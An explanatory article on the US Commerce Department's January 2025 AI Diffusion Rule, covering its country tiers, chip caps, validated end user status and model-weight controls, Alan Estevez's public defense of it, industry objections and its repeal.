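# Alan Estevez's defense of the AI Diffusion Rule, and the rule's repeal

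## Alan Estevez, his agency and the rule

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of US export controls, publicly defended it, while several industry groups and Nvidia, the leading designer of those chips, attacked it. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

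### From the Pentagon to export controls

Before taking the job, Estevez spent 36 years at the Defense Department. According to his official biography, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Alan F. Estevez*, he was the first career civil servant to serve as Assistant Secretary of Defense for Logistics and Materiel Readiness. His last post there was Principal Deputy Under Secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, where he managed how the department buys, contracts and supplies. His Pentagon duties also included overseeing DARPA, the military's advanced research agency, and sitting on the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). From 2017 he worked for the consulting firm Deloitte.

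President Biden then nominated him to lead the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Estevez (2021), in *Opening Statement of Alan Estevez*, told the Senate Banking Committee that he saw the new job as much like his old one at the Pentagon, where he had worked to give American forces better technology than their adversaries had. At BIS he would pursue the same goal by trying to keep critical American technology out of those adversaries' hands.

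The Senate confirmed Estevez on 31 March 2022, five weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. BIS officials had just helped assemble a coalition of 33 countries restricting exports to Russia, as Freifeld (2022) reported for Reuters, and the bureau was already central to the technology conflict with China. Estevez held the post until January 2025.

An export control is a legal limit on what sellers may send abroad. BIS keeps a list of goods, software and technology, many of them with both civilian and military uses. For each entry, it decides which destinations require a license and whether officials will review applications under a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a flat policy of denial. The controls can also cover a chip made in a foreign factory if the factory relies on American technology.

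Before 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had aimed its chip controls mainly at China. In October 2022 it began requiring a license to sell China advanced computing chips and the machines that make them. In October 2023 it revised the technical thresholds, added other countries of concern, and extended the license requirement to companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or parent company was in an arms-embargoed country. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, a key component of AI chips, along with more chipmaking equipment and software. BIS gave this history in the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule dealt with large numbers of chips, wherever they went, whereas the earlier controls rested on a judgment that even a small number was dangerous in certain hands.

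### Who could buy how many chips

The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any buyer in any country, with some exceptions. BIS measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), a score for computing power. The requirement covered every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, plus some weaker chips with high computing power for their size. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI models, scores about 15,800.

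That last figure helps in reading the rule, because BIS wrote its limits in TPP and almost everyone else discussed them in chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the official conversions. Dividing each TPP limit by its chip count yields roughly 15,800, so the conversions assume H100-class chips. A buyer of stronger chips would have reached every limit with fewer of them.

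What happened next depended on the buyer's country. Commentators usually speak of three tiers, though BIS did not number them.

The first tier consisted of 18 close allies and partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies there needed no license and faced no cap. The White House described this as "no restrictions", although the buyer had to sign a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies outside the group or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. Once a buyer's chips reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to file that certificate with BIS.

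The exemption also depended on who owned the buyer, so a company in Stockholm with a parent company in Beijing counted as Chinese. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, gives the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker majority-owned by the Chinese company Geely.

BIS changed nothing for the third tier, which consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China. It still reviewed applications to sell them advanced chips, in any quantity, under a presumption of denial.

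All other countries fell into the second tier, and most of the rule's provisions were meant for them. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, named Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore as economies with a lot at stake. Poland and Switzerland were also in the second tier because neither was on the list of 18.

A second-tier buyer had several ways to get chips. The simplest was an exemption for small orders, up to about 1,700 H100-class chips per buyer per calendar year. These orders needed no license and did not count toward any national total. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not get around it by ordering through several subsidiaries.

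Larger orders needed a license and were subject to a country cap. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for a country reached a total of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027. After that it would refuse. Every second-tier country had the same cap, from Iceland to India. Chips that a country had imported before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country were subtracted from the total. A government could have its cap raised, up to double, if it gave the US government assurances about protecting the chips. No country was listed as having such an agreement when the rule came out.

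Companies could get very large numbers of chips through validated end user (VEU) status, which BIS grants in advance to companies it has vetted. BIS had opened this status to data centers in October 2024, and the new rule split it into a national and a universal version. A company from any country outside the arms-embargoed group could apply for national VEU status, one country at a time. Its allowance began at about 40,000 chips in early 2025 and rose each quarter to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS set this schedule by estimating how large a computing cluster the most advanced AI models would need and keeping the allowance about 12 months behind that estimate.

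| Route for a second-tier buyer | Limit in TPP | H100-class chips, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 through 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country cap with a full government agreement | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| National VEU, first quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| National VEU, second quarter of 2025 | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
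| National VEU, last quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| National VEU, last quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| National VEU, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

A second-tier country could get more chips than the 50,000 cap allowed, because the cap covered only chips obtained through companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not vetted. BIS confirmed in its published answers to questions about the rule, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, that chips going to VEUs did not count against the country cap. Several national VEUs could also operate in the same country, each with its own allowance.

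The regulation's demanding guidelines for VEUs fill several pages, which the archive copy in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces in full. A VEU had to be free of ties to the militaries and military intelligence services that American export rules single out, and to rid its supply chain of advanced chips and networking equipment from companies in arms-embargoed countries. Its server rooms could not have windows. It needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and twice a year it had to report to BIS on the chips at each facility. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would prove that the chips were still in the right country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. No VEU could train one of the most advanced closed models in a second-tier country without separate permission, though it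 could run such models for customers there.

Universal VEU status was for companies from the United States and the 18 allies. With a single approval, a company could build data centers anywhere outside the arms-embargoed group, as long as it told BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new site. In exchange, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. These percentages applied to the combined AI computing power owned by the company, its parent and its subsidiaries.

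### Model weights

Chips were the larger part of the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also placed a control on AI models themselves for the first time. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model, and copying them takes only ordinary computer equipment. BIS required a license to send abroad the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published the weights) trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. It used the amount of computing as a proxy for the model's capability. BIS said a lower threshold would have been pointless because the weights of smaller models were already stored on servers around the world. Applications faced a presumption of denial if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and the 18 allies. The control also covered weights that a foreign company had trained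 abroad on chips under American jurisdiction.

The exceptions were wide. Companies from the United States and the allied countries could store controlled weights anywhere outside the arms-embargoed group without a license, if the facility met the security standards. Published weights were exempt. At the time BIS knew of no open-weight model past the 10^26 mark, and it judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks "for now". A closed model was also exempt if it was less capable than the best open-weight model. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, pointed out that this let the threshold rise as developers published stronger models. BIS also put no new restriction on using a model over the internet, so a hospital in Jakarta could have sent questions to the most advanced American model, provided that it never held a copy.

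### Dates

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public comments on it. It took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared two days later in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. BIS said it would count exports toward the country caps from the effective date, but companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, after the next administration had taken office. Comments were due the same day. Data centers had until 15 January 2026 to meet the main standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting.

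### Four buyers

To see how the limits would have worked together, suppose three companies in the same second-tier country each want H100-class chips, at 15,800 TPP per chip.

The first company wants 1,500 chips for a research center. They total 23.7 million TPP, under the small-order limit of 26.9 million, so the company needs no license. It must certify that it has not used up its allowance for the year, and the seller must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before shipping, as it must for any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 chips) or more. The company could buy roughly another 200 chips that year on the same terms, and its allowance would reset in January. BIS excluded sales through distributors from this exemption, so the company would have to buy directly.

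The second company wants 10,000 chips, or 158 million TPP. It needs a license, and the application must include a purchase order. BIS will presume approval if there is room under the country cap. This order uses a fifth of the cap, so five such companies would exhaust their country's ordinary licenses through 2027. A sixth company would have to wait for a government agreement or seek VEU status.

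The third company wants 60,000 chips for a large data center, or 948 million TPP. An ordinary license can't cover the order, which exceeds the country's entire cap by 158 million. A full government agreement would lift the cap to 1,580 million, enough for the order and about 40,000 chips for everyone else through 2027. National VEU status is the better route. Its allowance is too small in the first quarter of 2025, at 633 million, but rises to 949.5 million in the second, which covers the order with fewer than a hundred chips to spare. By 2027 the company could have more than five times as many chips as it first wanted, and none of them would count against its country's cap.

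The rule is less clear on whether the company could get that status without its government's help. In the section on applications, BIS wrote that government assurances "may be sought" before it granted national status. But the guidelines, as reproduced in AGORA, required an arrangement between the two governments for eligibility. On the stricter reading, the country's government would have had to reach an agreement with Washington before any local company could build at this scale.

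The fourth buyer is an American cloud company that owns a million H100-class chips and has universal VEU status. It must keep at least 500,000 of its chips in the United States, and at least 750,000 in the United States and allied countries combined. It can place up to 250,000 in second-tier countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it would have to build in at least four of those countries to use the full 250,000.

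The 70,000 chips in this last case exceed Malaysia's entire cap, so a single American company could have brought more computing power into the country than all of its unvetted buyers together could have bought in three years. The company's limits were shares of its total chips rather than fixed numbers, so adding chips at home allowed it to place more abroad. To put 100,000 chips in one second-tier country, the cloud company would first have needed about 1.43 million chips in total, with at least half of them in the United States.

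## Estevez's case for the rule in January 2025

Estevez contributed two sentences to BIS's press release of 13 January 2025, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). He said that AI would "only grow more powerful" and bring highly capable models with both civilian and military uses, and that the rule would protect national security "by ensuring the responsible diffusion of frontier AI technology across the world". He stated this goal but gave no reasons for the rule's method. Jake Sullivan, the National Security Advisor, was more specific in the same release, saying the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries, and would counter "serious circumvention" of American controls.

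Estevez gave his reasons the next day at CSIS. He spoke briefly, then took questions from Gregory Allen, who directs the think tank's AI center, and from journalists and others. In the transcript, CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology* (2025), Allen is friendly and supplies much of the evidence for Estevez's position. This has caused some confusion about who said what. The National, for instance, credits Estevez with Allen's remark that China was pursuing self-sufficiency "before the export controls".

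### Slowing China down

Estevez began with AI's military uses, saying that it improves command and control, targeting, logistics and autonomous warfare. He said later generations of models ("not the models that are there today") would also help with cyberattacks and with what he called "biological development capabilities".

The second half of that was a forecast, and the Bureau of Industry and Security explained the basis for it in the rule's preamble. The bureau cited a 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. It gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that could provide non-experts with protocols and troubleshooting help. Sullivan also relied on forecasts, telling reporters that many leading developers expected AI to surpass humans "in the very near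 future" in fields from physics to electrical engineering, according to *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security* (Stoddart, 2025).

Building such models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which BIS had been restricting China from buying for a little over two years. Estevez did not think this would stop China. "The realistic answer is no," he said, because Chinese engineers were very good, many had studied at the same universities as their American counterparts, and they would find new methods. He said China was free to modernize its military, but "they just shouldn't be doing it with our stuff". He compared his job to running down an alley "throwing garbage cans behind me", and repeated the comparison in *‘We’ve impeded China’*, a Financial Times interview from his second-to-last day in office. Slowing China would help only if the United States kept advancing,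 and Estevez said several times that it had to keep out-innovating China as well.

Export controls also have to be updated, both to correct mistakes and to respond to workarounds. By Estevez's account, BIS set the chip thresholds of October 2022 in the wrong place. Almost nobody on his team had made a semiconductor, so he spent a lot of time with chipmakers and AI companies learning what makes a good AI chip, and BIS corrected the thresholds a year later. Estevez also said that "the adversary has a vote," and by then Chinese factories were finding a way around the ban on the best chipmaking machines. They used older machines and printed each layer of a chip in several passes, which caused so many defects that an unsubsidized company would lose money. BIS responded with the rule of December 2024.

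Allen offered two pieces of evidence that the export controls were working. The head of DeepSeek, then usually regarded as China's best AI developer, had called them his company's biggest challenge. And someone in touch with Huawei's suppliers had told Allen that SMIC, the factory making Huawei's AI chips, was stuck below 20,000 wafers a month, with only 20% of the chips usable. Estevez agreed that the controls were working but was wary of saying so, which he called "the road to oblivion".

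The DeepSeek statement is decent evidence that the controls hurt, but the SMIC figures are second-hand. Allen also pointed out that DeepSeek had trained a competitive model on Nvidia's H800, which BIS had let through because it set the first thresholds wrong, so it's hard to tell from this case how much a well-designed control would have achieved. The larger problem is that all of this evidence is about selling chips and machines to China, which the AI Diffusion Rule barely changed, so it doesn't explain why India needed a cap.

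### From China to everyone else

Estevez said the rule was about data centers around the world, how people used them, and how to protect the model weights inside. He saw a danger that someone could steal the weights, or that someone in a hostile country could remotely use a model running in a data center abroad.

The rule had thorough protections against the theft of model weights. The guidelines in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required an approved data center to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data, and to limit how fast information could leave through any connection that reached the weights. If a connection was fast enough to leak the whole model in six months or less, the company could offer access only through a narrow interface that it had reviewed for this kind of attack. For a model whose weights fill one terabyte, that threshold is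 about 63 kilobytes a second, slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

For remote use, BIS made approved companies responsible for keeping Chinese military and intelligence bodies off their chips. But it left other customers free to use models over the internet, and the guidelines also let them rent chips to run their own models. BIS would prohibit this only if the government put equivalent restrictions on data centers in the United States. An ordinary Chinese company could therefore have kept doing what Estevez had described as a danger. He didn't seem to have a settled view. He said "have at it" about a hostile country using an open-source model for nuclear modeling, then added that officials would probably want to look at that.

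Neither danger explains the country caps. A thief can steal weights from a data center with 5,000 chips as well as from one with 50,000, and a country's total number of chips is a poor measure of how well its data centers are guarded. Estevez made a case for security standards. The caps did give companies a reason to accept those standards, since a buyer that wanted a very large number of chips had to become a validated end user, but Estevez did not make this argument at CSIS.

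Sullivan came closer to it in a call with reporters. Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes* reports that he said the rule would encourage trading partners to use "trusted vendors" and make it hard for competitors to evade controls through smuggling and remote access. He also didn't want the computing capacity behind the most advanced AI to move abroad, as chip and battery manufacturing had. These are reasons to care about how many chips go where, though the last is partly about industry and has little to do with keeping chips from China's army.

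Estevez finished with reassurance about trade. He said a bank building a server farm for its own calculations "doesn't even require a license", because it would be far below the limit for small orders. Bigger buyers could get a license or validated end user status, rely on an agreement between governments, or use American cloud companies. He added that only a few companies build data centers on a global scale.

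He was right about the routes, though how much they reassured a buyer depended on where it was. An unnamed senior official told reporters that the rule would do away with long licensing delays "for even smaller quantities of chips", according to Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage* (2025). This was an improvement for buyers who already needed licenses. But BIS also wrote in its press release that it was extending the requirement to "a broad set of additional countries", where large buyers now faced a procedure they had not faced before. The White House's claim that small orders covered the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders is limited evidence too, because it refers to the number of orders rather than the number of chips, and a single large data center can take more chips than a hundred banks.

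### Did the controls push China to build its own chips?

Allen raised the critics' objection that cutting China off from American chips gave it more reason to develop its own. "So I believe President Xi," Estevez replied. China had announced its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, a decade earlier, well before the chip controls, and the intelligence he had read indicated that it was already trying to develop its own chips. He also said he would rather China spent its money on semiconductors than on missiles. Allen added that China had built up its electric car industry without any American export controls to provoke it.

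This refutes the claim that the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency, but not the claim that they sped it up. Estevez half conceded the point, saying that the controls "probably" irked China and confirmed its belief that it was doing the right thing, but he insisted that nothing BIS did was "expediting that path". A government can pay for factories, but it can't easily make customers want a worse chip. A Chinese AI company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to buy from Huawei. When it can't, Huawei gets the order and learns from the customer's complaints. China built its electric car industry without such controls, so that example doesn't show how fast it builds an industry under them.

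His better reply was about supply. BIS had put 120 Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, its list of companies that need a license to receive American goods, to deny them parts for the machines they were copying. If Huawei's factory can't get good machines, extra demand won't help Huawei much for a while. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the only evidence Estevez cited was classified reading.

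He gave a fuller answer in June 2026, in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. He said China habitually learned a technology, undercut the market and then owned it, so continued American sales would keep China dependent only "for a period of time". This is a stronger argument than the one he made at CSIS, because it compares the controls with continued sales. An earlier commentary in The Wire China, from before the rule's compliance date, argued instead that DeepSeek's success and Huawei's steadily improving chip designs were beginning to show the limits of the controls.

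### The "fool's errand"

Three weeks before the event, Estevez's boss, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, told The Wall Street Journal, "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" (Ward and Fitch, 2024, *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a ‘Fool’s Errand’*). Someone watching the event online asked whether Raimondo was calling the BIS strategy foolish.

Estevez said the quotation had to be read in context. He said Raimondo had been arguing that public money for American chipmaking was critical to national security, and that there was "no stronger advocate" for giving BIS more resources. The interview mostly supports his account. Raimondo told Ward and Fitch that the CHIPS and Science Act, the $53 billion law that subsidizes American chip factories and research, "matters more than export controls". She called the controls "speed bumps", much the same idea as the garbage cans.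 In a passage that Asia Times also quoted, she said, "We have to run faster, out innovate them."

Raimondo and Estevez did disagree about whether the controls were slowing China down, if Ward and Fitch paraphrased her correctly. They reported her view that the restrictions had not held back China's progress, while Estevez told the CSIS audience that they had impeded China's ability to make the best chips and the AI models that depend on them. Estevez didn't address the disagreement or estimate how much time the controls had gained. The closest figure that week came from an unnamed official on the press call, who put the American lead in AI models at six to 18 months, but nobody said how much of that lead was due to export controls.

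### Timing

Brett Fortnam, a reporter for the trade publication Inside U.S. Trade, asked why BIS was rushing. It had issued one rule the day before and another that morning, and two more were coming the next day. Estevez said that changes of government are hard. New officials have to find the light switch, get their badges and work out whom to talk to, and "you can lose months". He wanted to leave his successor a clean slate. He said the new team had 120 days to discuss the AI Diffusion Rule and "plenty of time to make adjustments".

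This answer suits a finished rule with bipartisan support better than it suits the AI Diffusion Rule. Estevez called the rule "massive", and Raimondo was telling reporters that she expected the next administration to change it. A successor who must decide within months whether to keep, rewrite or drop a global licensing system does not have a clean slate. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Biden administration meant to make Trump's team work from its blueprint.

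The 120-day comment period was much longer than usual, according to Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who had worked on AI policy under Biden. He told Breaking Defense that he understood the government had extended it because of industry's concerns. But the period ended on 15 May, the day compliance began. The new administration therefore couldn't read all the comments and then change the rule before companies had to comply, unless it postponed the deadline.

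Other officials gave a different reason for hurrying, which Estevez did not use. One told reporters that the United States was in "a critical window" with China in which "every minute counts", and that waiting would lead to stockpiling. Export Compliance Daily reported that Huawei had once bought enough chips for years of telecom base stations before strict controls reached it. The official's argument fits badly with the rule's four-month delay before compliance, which also left time to stockpile. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in the preamble that the delay would give companies time to get to know the rule and comment on it, which is a sensible aim but hard to reconcile with the claim that every minute counted.

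### Parallel processing and foreign staff

Fortnam also asked about critics' claim that China could use "parallel processing" to get the same results as with the restricted chips. He seems to have meant that a large computation can be split among many weaker chips working at once. Estevez replied that he wasn't sure what Fortnam meant, and that he knew of no such thing that would give China access "through any process that we have" in the rule. He apparently thought the question was about loopholes in the licensing, and he didn't answer the objection before the conversation moved on.

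Estevez told The Wire China 17 months later that China has to string together chips that are "not as good" in a much more complex way, with weaker software, more power and higher costs. So parallel processing works, but it has drawbacks. This is consistent with the claim that controls slow China without stopping it, though how large the drawbacks are depends on how many weaker chips China can make or buy.

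A master's student at Georgetown asked how BIS could enforce the new control on model weights when American AI companies relied heavily on foreign staff. Estevez said that companies want to stay in business and have their own reasons to protect their models. His answer addresses the risk that a company would send its weights abroad on purpose, but the student was asking about staff, and a company's self-interest won't restrain an employee who means to steal from it.

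The rule's text covers this in more detail than Estevez did. American export law normally treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even inside the United States. BIS exempted permanent, regular employees of companies from the United States and the allied countries, so an American lab would not have needed a license to let a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff work with its weights. The guidelines for validated end users' data centers, though, barred unescorted access by anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country. BIS had evidently decided that labs needed foreign researchers and that it would restrict physical access to data centers instead.

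### What Estevez left undefended

Estevez told the audience, unprompted, that BIS was badly short of resources. Apart from money for one new office, its budget had been essentially flat since 2010, while license applications had at least doubled. Its computer system was so old that staff had to search by hand to check the bureau's dealings with a company on the Entity List. He wanted more agents, more licensing officers and better software. He meant this as advice for Congress, but it is also an objection to his own rule, under which the same staff would have tracked a running total for every capped country, vetted data center companies, and handled certifications and twice-yearly reports from around the world. On the press call, an official had said that BIS had enough people to enforce the rule. The official also said that the rule's structure would help the bureau see where chips went,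 which is plausible if staff have time to read the reports.

Nvidia had attacked the rule in a public statement the day before, but neither Estevez nor anyone else at the event mentioned the statement. He named the company twice, once among the chipmakers he had consulted and once in answer to a question about former BIS officials who lobby for industry. He said he had no problem with companies disliking his decisions, and added, "I want Nvidia to be successful." He then came close to stating the industry's main complaint, saying that if a control hurt a company so much that the United States lost "the innovation space", that would be a national security risk too. He called the balance a tightrope but did not say how BIS had judged it in this rule.

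He also did not explain the size of the country cap, or why it was the same for every country. He may have had doubts himself, since in 2026 he said he "wasn't a big fan of some of the factors" in the rule, though he did not name them.

Estevez said nothing about how the government had picked the 18 allies, although two journalists asked him about allies in general. According to Export Compliance Daily, the administration said it picked them because they already had strong rules for protecting AI technology. Estevez advised his successors to keep negotiating with friendly governments and to be careful about imposing American rules on countries that host American troops. The rule had put Poland, which hosted thousands of those troops, in the second tier.

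## The objections from Nvidia and the industry, and what answers them

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, published the company's response on 13 January 2025, the day the rule came out. He called it a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". He wrote that it would restrict "mainstream computing applications" worldwide, weaken American competitiveness and do nothing for American security. Trump was due to take office a week later, and Finkle also praised his first administration's approach to AI and looked forward to a return to such policies.

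Nvidia had more than 80% of the market for graphics processing units, the chips behind most AI systems, according to Fortune (2025). A second Fortune (2025) article reported that Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States and got 17% of its revenue from China. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expected the rule to hurt Nvidia more than anyone. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion of the rule, he said American and allied buyers would not take all the chips Nvidia could no longer sell elsewhere, because Western data centers were short of room.

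Cloud companies had mixed interests. Patel thought those with universal validated end user (VEU) status would "benefit massively", but they would also face limits on where they could build. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS expected to break the 7% limit for a single second-tier country. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in one year, more than half of it in the United States, so it could easily meet the requirement to keep half its computing power at home, but it objected to the limits on the rest.

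The trade groups spoke for the same companies. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) represents firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, as Freifeld noted for Reuters, and the Semiconductor Industry Association's members account for 99% of the American chip industry by revenue. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another early critic, is a think tank and does not sell chips. ITIF's speaker page for Ken Glueck, Oracle's chief critic of the rule, lists him on a panel on chip controls that ITIF held three days after the rule came out.

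Anthropic, the rule's main corporate supporter, had an interest too, since fewer chips for Malaysia would have meant more for AI developers like itself. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic wrote that a chip shortage was holding American labs back, and that there were too few chips to build at full scale both at home and abroad.

### Gaming, hospitals and banks

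Finkle wrote that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs". This is misleading at best, because the license requirement for second-tier countries covered only data-center chips, as Lennart Heim, an AI researcher at the policy institute RAND, explained on ChinaTalk. "Any gamer in Saudi Arabia, UAE, India is fine," he said. Finkle could reply that gaming and data-center chips share a lot of technology, but most readers would have thought he meant that the rule restricted gaming computers. Heim did think the complaint could become fairer over time, because chips keep improving and a high-end Apple desktop chip might one day cross BIS's threshold if the agency never raised it.

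Oracle made a better version of the argument. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) pointed out that most AI chips in commercial clouds do routine work such as detecting fraud or improving search results. He asked what would happen to banks that run cloud equipment in their own buildings, or to a national health system. He was right that the rule's limits were based on the number of chips, with little regard for their purpose.

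Estevez's reply about the bank's server farm holds for most of these users, because the small-order exemption covered purchases that Anthropic valued at roughly $40 million. Glueck called the exemption "almost meaningless", but he was writing about a draft on 5 January. He described small orders as subject to country caps, which did not apply to them in the final rule.

Some of the rule's supporters thought the exemption was too generous. Anthropic wanted a lower limit, and so did the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that favored keeping country tiers. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposed about 300 chips, doubling each year for three years, because a buyer could set up several shell organizations and collect 1,700 chips through each. The exemption answers the objection about ordinary uses for nearly all individual hospitals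 and banks, but less well for a local cloud company that rents chips to thousands of them.

### Was there a smuggling problem to solve?

Glueck called worries about diversion "unfounded", arguing that suppliers control the chips tightly and cloud companies watch equipment that earns them money. But *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concluded that smuggling had probably been large enough to significantly undermine the controls on China. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, told ChinaTalk about reports of a data center whose operators packed up and shipped out everything after Nvidia had inspected the site once to check that its chips were in place.

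Some of the supporters' evidence is less relevant. Anthropic cited a ring that sent 53,000 banned American chips, worth $12 million in total, to China through South Korea. That's about $226 per chip, when a data-center AI chip cost around $30,000, so these were other kinds of chips. Anthropic's other main example, a $390 million case in Singapore over servers with Nvidia chips, is much more relevant, though prosecutors had only made allegations at that point.

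Glueck is probably right that nobody could take a hundred thousand chips from Oracle unnoticed. But the smugglers in these accounts were shell companies and obscure data-center operators, and the rule would have forced them to either stay small or submit to inspection. Finkle is therefore wrong that the rule would do nothing for security. No one knows how much smuggling it would have stopped, partly because it exempted small orders.

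### Partners in the second tier

The rule left 17 of the European Union's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32 outside the first tier. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* that leaders of partners like Poland were asking why Washington had put them in the second tier. He had just been in Warsaw to announce a $700 million data center expansion with Prime Minister Donald Tusk. Microsoft had its own reasons for reporting the leaders' question, but the Carnegie Endowment also reported complaints from India and Israel. Janet Egan of CNAS said the European Commission had complained about damage to the EU's single market (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule*, Lawfare podcast).

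Some second-tier countries would have been better off under the rule. Since October 2023 sellers had needed a license for every shipment to the Gulf states and much of Central Asia, and officials negotiated the conditions in private. Heim said on the same podcast that companies could now read the conditions in the rule and get one approval for many shipments. CSIS expected the United Arab Emirates to welcome this. The argument doesn't apply to Poland, where buyers had not needed licenses before.

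CSIS guessed that Washington had unofficially accepted only allies that would enforce export controls as strictly as the United States does. The Carnegie Endowment thought the rule's basic structure made sense, but it judged Poland, Portugal, Israel and Switzerland to be low smuggling risks and suggested that a new first tier could include the whole EU. It also faulted the rule for not mentioning any way for countries to move up a tier, and Anthropic wanted one too. The objection is valid, and the rule's defenders largely conceded it.

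They disagreed with industry about the rule's consequences. Egan accepted that it would erode trust in American technology, but doubted that governments would pay to replace American AI chips. She pointed out that the United States and its partners had complained for eight or nine years about depending on China for critical minerals but had done little to find other suppliers.

### One cap for every country

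A cap of 50,000 H100s would have allowed one chip for about every 29,000 people in India and one for about every 16 in the Solomon Islands, which makes no sense as a measure of need. The best defense of the cap is that most countries would never have reached it. Goodrich noted that the newest nuclear-weapons supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, then the fastest in the United States, had 44,000 graphics chips, so any second-tier country could have built one as large. The Carnegie Endowment thought the cap would allow much of the commercial use in most countries, but expected India to reach it quickly.

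No country was near its cap when the rule came out, because BIS counted only chips exported from that month on. No public tally showed how many chips each country was buying, and Goodrich said only the suppliers knew, so construction plans are the best evidence. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis data, reported that Malaysia had 100 megawatts of data center capacity in 2023 and would have about 3,500 by 2027, nearly half of it suited to the most advanced Nvidia chips. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the chips allowed under the cap would have used about 70 megawatts. Malaysia was planning more than 20 times that for advanced chips alone. India had about 3,000 megawatts planned, but that figure isn't broken down by type of chip.

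Validated end users could have equipped many of these data centers with chips that didn't count toward the caps. India relied heavily on American cloud companies, which could apply for that status. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Supporters of the rule could fairly say that they wanted to limit this kind of Chinese demand. Patel, who was more interested in the market than in defending the rule, called Malaysia's growth "a significant red flag".

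The uniform cap was arbitrary. It was harmless in most countries but likely to bind in a few with large plans, and the case for a higher cap is strongest for India. The 7% limit on each approved company in any one country is also hard to defend. The Carnegie Endowment thought it added little security on top of the 25% limit for the second tier as a whole, and recommended dropping it.

Glueck's estimate that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80% is far too high. According to CSIS, more than three quarters of AI data center capacity was already in the United States and the 18 allied countries, where buyers faced no cap.

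CSIS raised another problem, which is that BIS fixed the caps in computing power while chips kept getting faster:

| Chip | Country cap | Small orders per year | National VEU, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 50,000 | 1,700 | 320,000 |
| B200 | 22,000 | 740 | 141,000 |
| GB300 | 13,200 | 450 | 84,000 |
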